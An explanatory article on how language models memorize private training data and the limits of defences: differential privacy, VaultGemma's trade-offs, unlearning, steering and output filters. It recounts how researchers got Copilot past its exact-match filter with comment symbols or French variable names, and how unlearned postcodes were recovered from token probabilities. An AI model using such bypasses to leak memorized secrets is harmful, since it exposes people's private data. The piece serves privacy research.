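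ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of a result, and δ (delta) is a very small extra allowance. At ε = 2, including the notes can make any output at most about 7.4 times (e²) as likely, plus δ.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible additives and 250 possible temperatures, and a model trained without the notes would name the right pair once in 250,000 answers. With the notes in training, the chance of a given answer naming that pair would be at most about 1 in 34,000, plus δ. Differential privacy protects ideas as well as wording because this limit applies to everything the model might output, whether it repeats her sentences or paraphrases the recipe.

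The protection weakens when the recipe appears in several records. For k records, the limit becomes e^(kε). At ε = 2, two records could make an output 55 times as likely, and six could make it about 163,000 times as likely. If δ is ignored, a model trained on six chats that contain the recipe could give it in up to 65 per cent of answers without breaking the guarantee. With seven chats, the formula sets no limit. These are worst cases, and *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* notes that the real leakage is often smaller than the limit.

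What counts as a record also matters. One person can contribute thousands of training examples, so *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) treats all of a user's text as a single record. That would cover the chemist mentioning the recipe in six chats, but not six of her colleagues each mentioning it in one. A provider could in principle treat the whole firm as one record, but it would need to know which accounts belong to the firm, and de-identification removes that information. It would also have to cover chats by anyone outside the firm who knew the recipe, such as a supplier.

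The sender can also apply a version of differential privacy before the text leaves her computer. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a way to do this by randomly altering characters in the prompt. But the altered prompt still has to be useful. If software protected the chemist's temperature at ε = 2 by sometimes swapping it at random for one of the 249 other possible temperatures, it could send the true one only about 3 per cent of the time. If the answer doesn't depend on the temperature, writing "T" in its place is simpler.

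### What VaultGemma gave up

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, has 1 billion weights and was pre-trained entirely with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion. It protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, and two copies of the same sequence count as two records.

Google's researchers ran the standard 50-token test on about a million samples of the training data and found no exact or near copies. The same test showed some memorization in every other Gemma model they compared.

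This safeguard lowered the model's quality. It performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On a set of trivia questions, it scored 11.2 per cent, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, scored 39.8 per cent.

Under this guarantee, if a fact appears in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain, according to *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025). So the guarantee would protect the chemist's notes on their own, but it would protect the recipe much less if her whole department had discussed it.

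In practice, differential privacy can protect more than its formula guarantees. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. When ε was 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. But the dataset was tiny, and noise easily obscures a fact in so little data. VaultGemma's training averaged the noise over about half a million sequences at each step, and the model could still learn widely repeated facts.

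Models trained this way also tend to make up facts they haven't learned. When Ramesh and colleagues asked for encyclopedia articles on scientific subjects, about 40 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. The false claims might make a leaked secret harder to pick out, but they also make the model less useful to everyone else.

A provider could use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, which takes less computation than using it throughout training. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has fine-tuned models with several billion weights this way. This approach would not protect secrets from leaked web pages, because the model would already have been trained on them in pre-training. It would protect the chemist better, since chats typically enter in post-training.

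However, training with differential privacy may teach the model very little. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles, some of them about AI systems newer than the model. When the model wrote about those systems, 32.9 per cent of its claims were correct before fine-tuning and 37.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 8, 31.6 per cent were correct, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful about them. A provider that wants its model to learn new chemistry from users' chats would have little reason to train it this way.

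### Can a provider remove a secret after training?

If the chemist complains after a model has trained on her notes, the provider can try unlearning, which means changing the weights to remove particular material without retraining the model from scratch. A common method reverses the training step, making each next token of the notes less probable rather than more, and uses a second set of texts to help the model keep its other abilities.

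Making a trained model forget specific text can work well for exact wording. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) targeted passwords, keys and personal details that code models had memorized, and left the surrounding code alone. In a model with 7 billion weights, they reduced memorization of the chosen items by about 94 per cent and kept 99 per cent of the model's performance. Removing each item took about 47 seconds. Their measures compare the model's output with the original text, so they don't show whether the model could still describe the removed material in other words.

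A secret that no longer appears in a model's answers may still be in its weights. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught a model the details of 400 invented people and then made it unlearn some of them (*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*). One of the resulting models, which had unlearned through training in reverse, wrote nonsense when asked for the forgotten postcodes. But the reverse training had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's probability ranking, so the researchers could recover up to 97 per cent of the postcode information by choosing the least probable letter or digit at each step.

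The same trick recovered nothing from a model that had never seen those postcodes, so the unlearned model must still have held them. The test covered only five people's postcodes, and the researchers knew the format and could see the model's token probabilities, so a stranger using a chatbot could not do the same. The result matters more for an open-weight model, or for a provider that tells a regulator it has deleted something.

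Removed material can also return without a deliberate attack. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when developers fine-tune them on harmless data. In earlier experiments, training on similar questions revived email addresses in much the same way. A provider that removes the recipe from a model and then keeps training it would have to test for the recipe again.

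Unlearning an idea is harder because the model may still be able to infer it from other knowledge. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a model that can't recall a fact directly can often work it out from related facts in several steps. If a model forgets 143 degrees but still knows that the additive fails to bond below 142 and breaks down above 144, it can reconstruct the answer. The paper proposes finding these chains of reasoning and removing enough of the related facts to block them all, which makes the model forget more thoroughly than removing the fact alone. For the recipe, some of those related facts might be ordinary chemistry that other users need.

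The provider also has to find all the training data from which the model learned the secret. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using song lyrics and books. They found text from the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training collection. Its lyrics also appeared on the web in a computer code file and a sandwich review.

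They then asked six models to forget 50 works each. Even when the researchers supplied the exact passages that they would later test, the results were far from selective:

- The number of passages that someone could extract from the chosen works fell by 99.4 per cent on average.
- The number from works that nobody had asked to remove fell by 86.3 per cent.
- Accuracy on questions about the contents of the works fell by 6.5 percentage points.
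- Scores on a test of general reasoning fell by 15.9 points.

Jha and colleagues wanted the models to retain information about the contents, since a singer who objects to copied lyrics may not mind if a model can describe what the song is about. The chemist wants that information gone too, so a method that removes her sentences but leaves the model able to answer questions about them would not help her.

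### Steering a model away from memorized text

A provider can also intervene while the model writes, without changing its weights. Zhang, Shang and Li's steering method changes the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each token.

To find where memorization occurs, the researchers compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question. If a training document gives Alice's phone number, both models can predict the word "is" after "Alice's phone number", but only the one that has memorized the document will give the right digits a high probability. They use such differences to find a pattern in the model's internal numbers that tends to accompany memorized text. When that pattern is strong enough as the model generates text, the software makes the memorized token less likely.

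The method reduced exact copying, but the model paraphrased some of the text it no longer copied exactly. The table shows results for a model with 2.8 billion weights on texts chosen because it had memorized them. An output counts as similar in meaning if it wasn't an exact copy but an embedding model scored its similarity to the original above 0.8. The last column adds the figures for exact copies and outputs similar in meaning.

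| Strength of steering | Exact copy | Similar in meaning only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 30.7% | 84.2% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 35.6% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 29.9% | 44.0% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 25.9% | 36.6% |
| 30 | 4.6% | 19.8% | 24.4% |

Weak steering cut the share of exact copies by more than half, but the share of outputs that were similar only in meaning rose from 30.7 to 35.6 per cent. A provider that counted only exact copies would overestimate how well the method worked, though it still reduced the combined share by 24 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call their measure of meaning a rough proxy, since two texts can be similar without one revealing the other's secrets. They don't claim that steering prevents a model from memorizing ideas.

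Stronger steering reduced both kinds of output but could seriously harm the model's performance. In the experiment with customer records, when there were three copies of each record, it cut the share that the model gave out in full from 77 to 1 per cent, but the model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 61 to 22 per cent. With eight copies, the model still gave out 84 per cent of the records.

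### Why blocking exact matches isn't enough

An output filter, the last safeguard before a stranger sees an answer, blocks text that matches the training data. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested the filter in GitHub's Copilot, which at the time blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code.

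Researchers tried to get Copilot to complete a well-known function from the video game Quake. When they typed its opening lines, Copilot's filter for exact matches blocked the rest. When they put a comment symbol in front of each line, Copilot completed the whole function with the same symbol on every line. It also completed the function when they translated the variable names into French. Neither version matched the original exactly, so the filter let both through.

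The researchers then built a stricter filter of their own. Before the model adds a token, the software checks whether the token would complete a short run of tokens from the training data, and if so makes the model choose another. The filter blocks every exact match on its list, but models still produced near-copies without anyone trying to trick them, by misspelling a word, changing the punctuation or writing "&" for "and". Even without a filter, counting near-copies as well as exact ones could double the measured amount of memorization.

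To save space, Ippolito and colleagues listed only runs of tokens that appeared more than once in the training data, since models are most likely to memorize those. This reduced the list for 800 gigabytes of text from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. A filter built this way would miss a passage that appeared only in the chemist's notes.

Even a complete list would not stop the model from recommending her additive at 143 degrees in new wording. A filter could compare meanings instead, but it would have to identify which chemistry was secret, and it might block the same advice when the model had learned it from a textbook.
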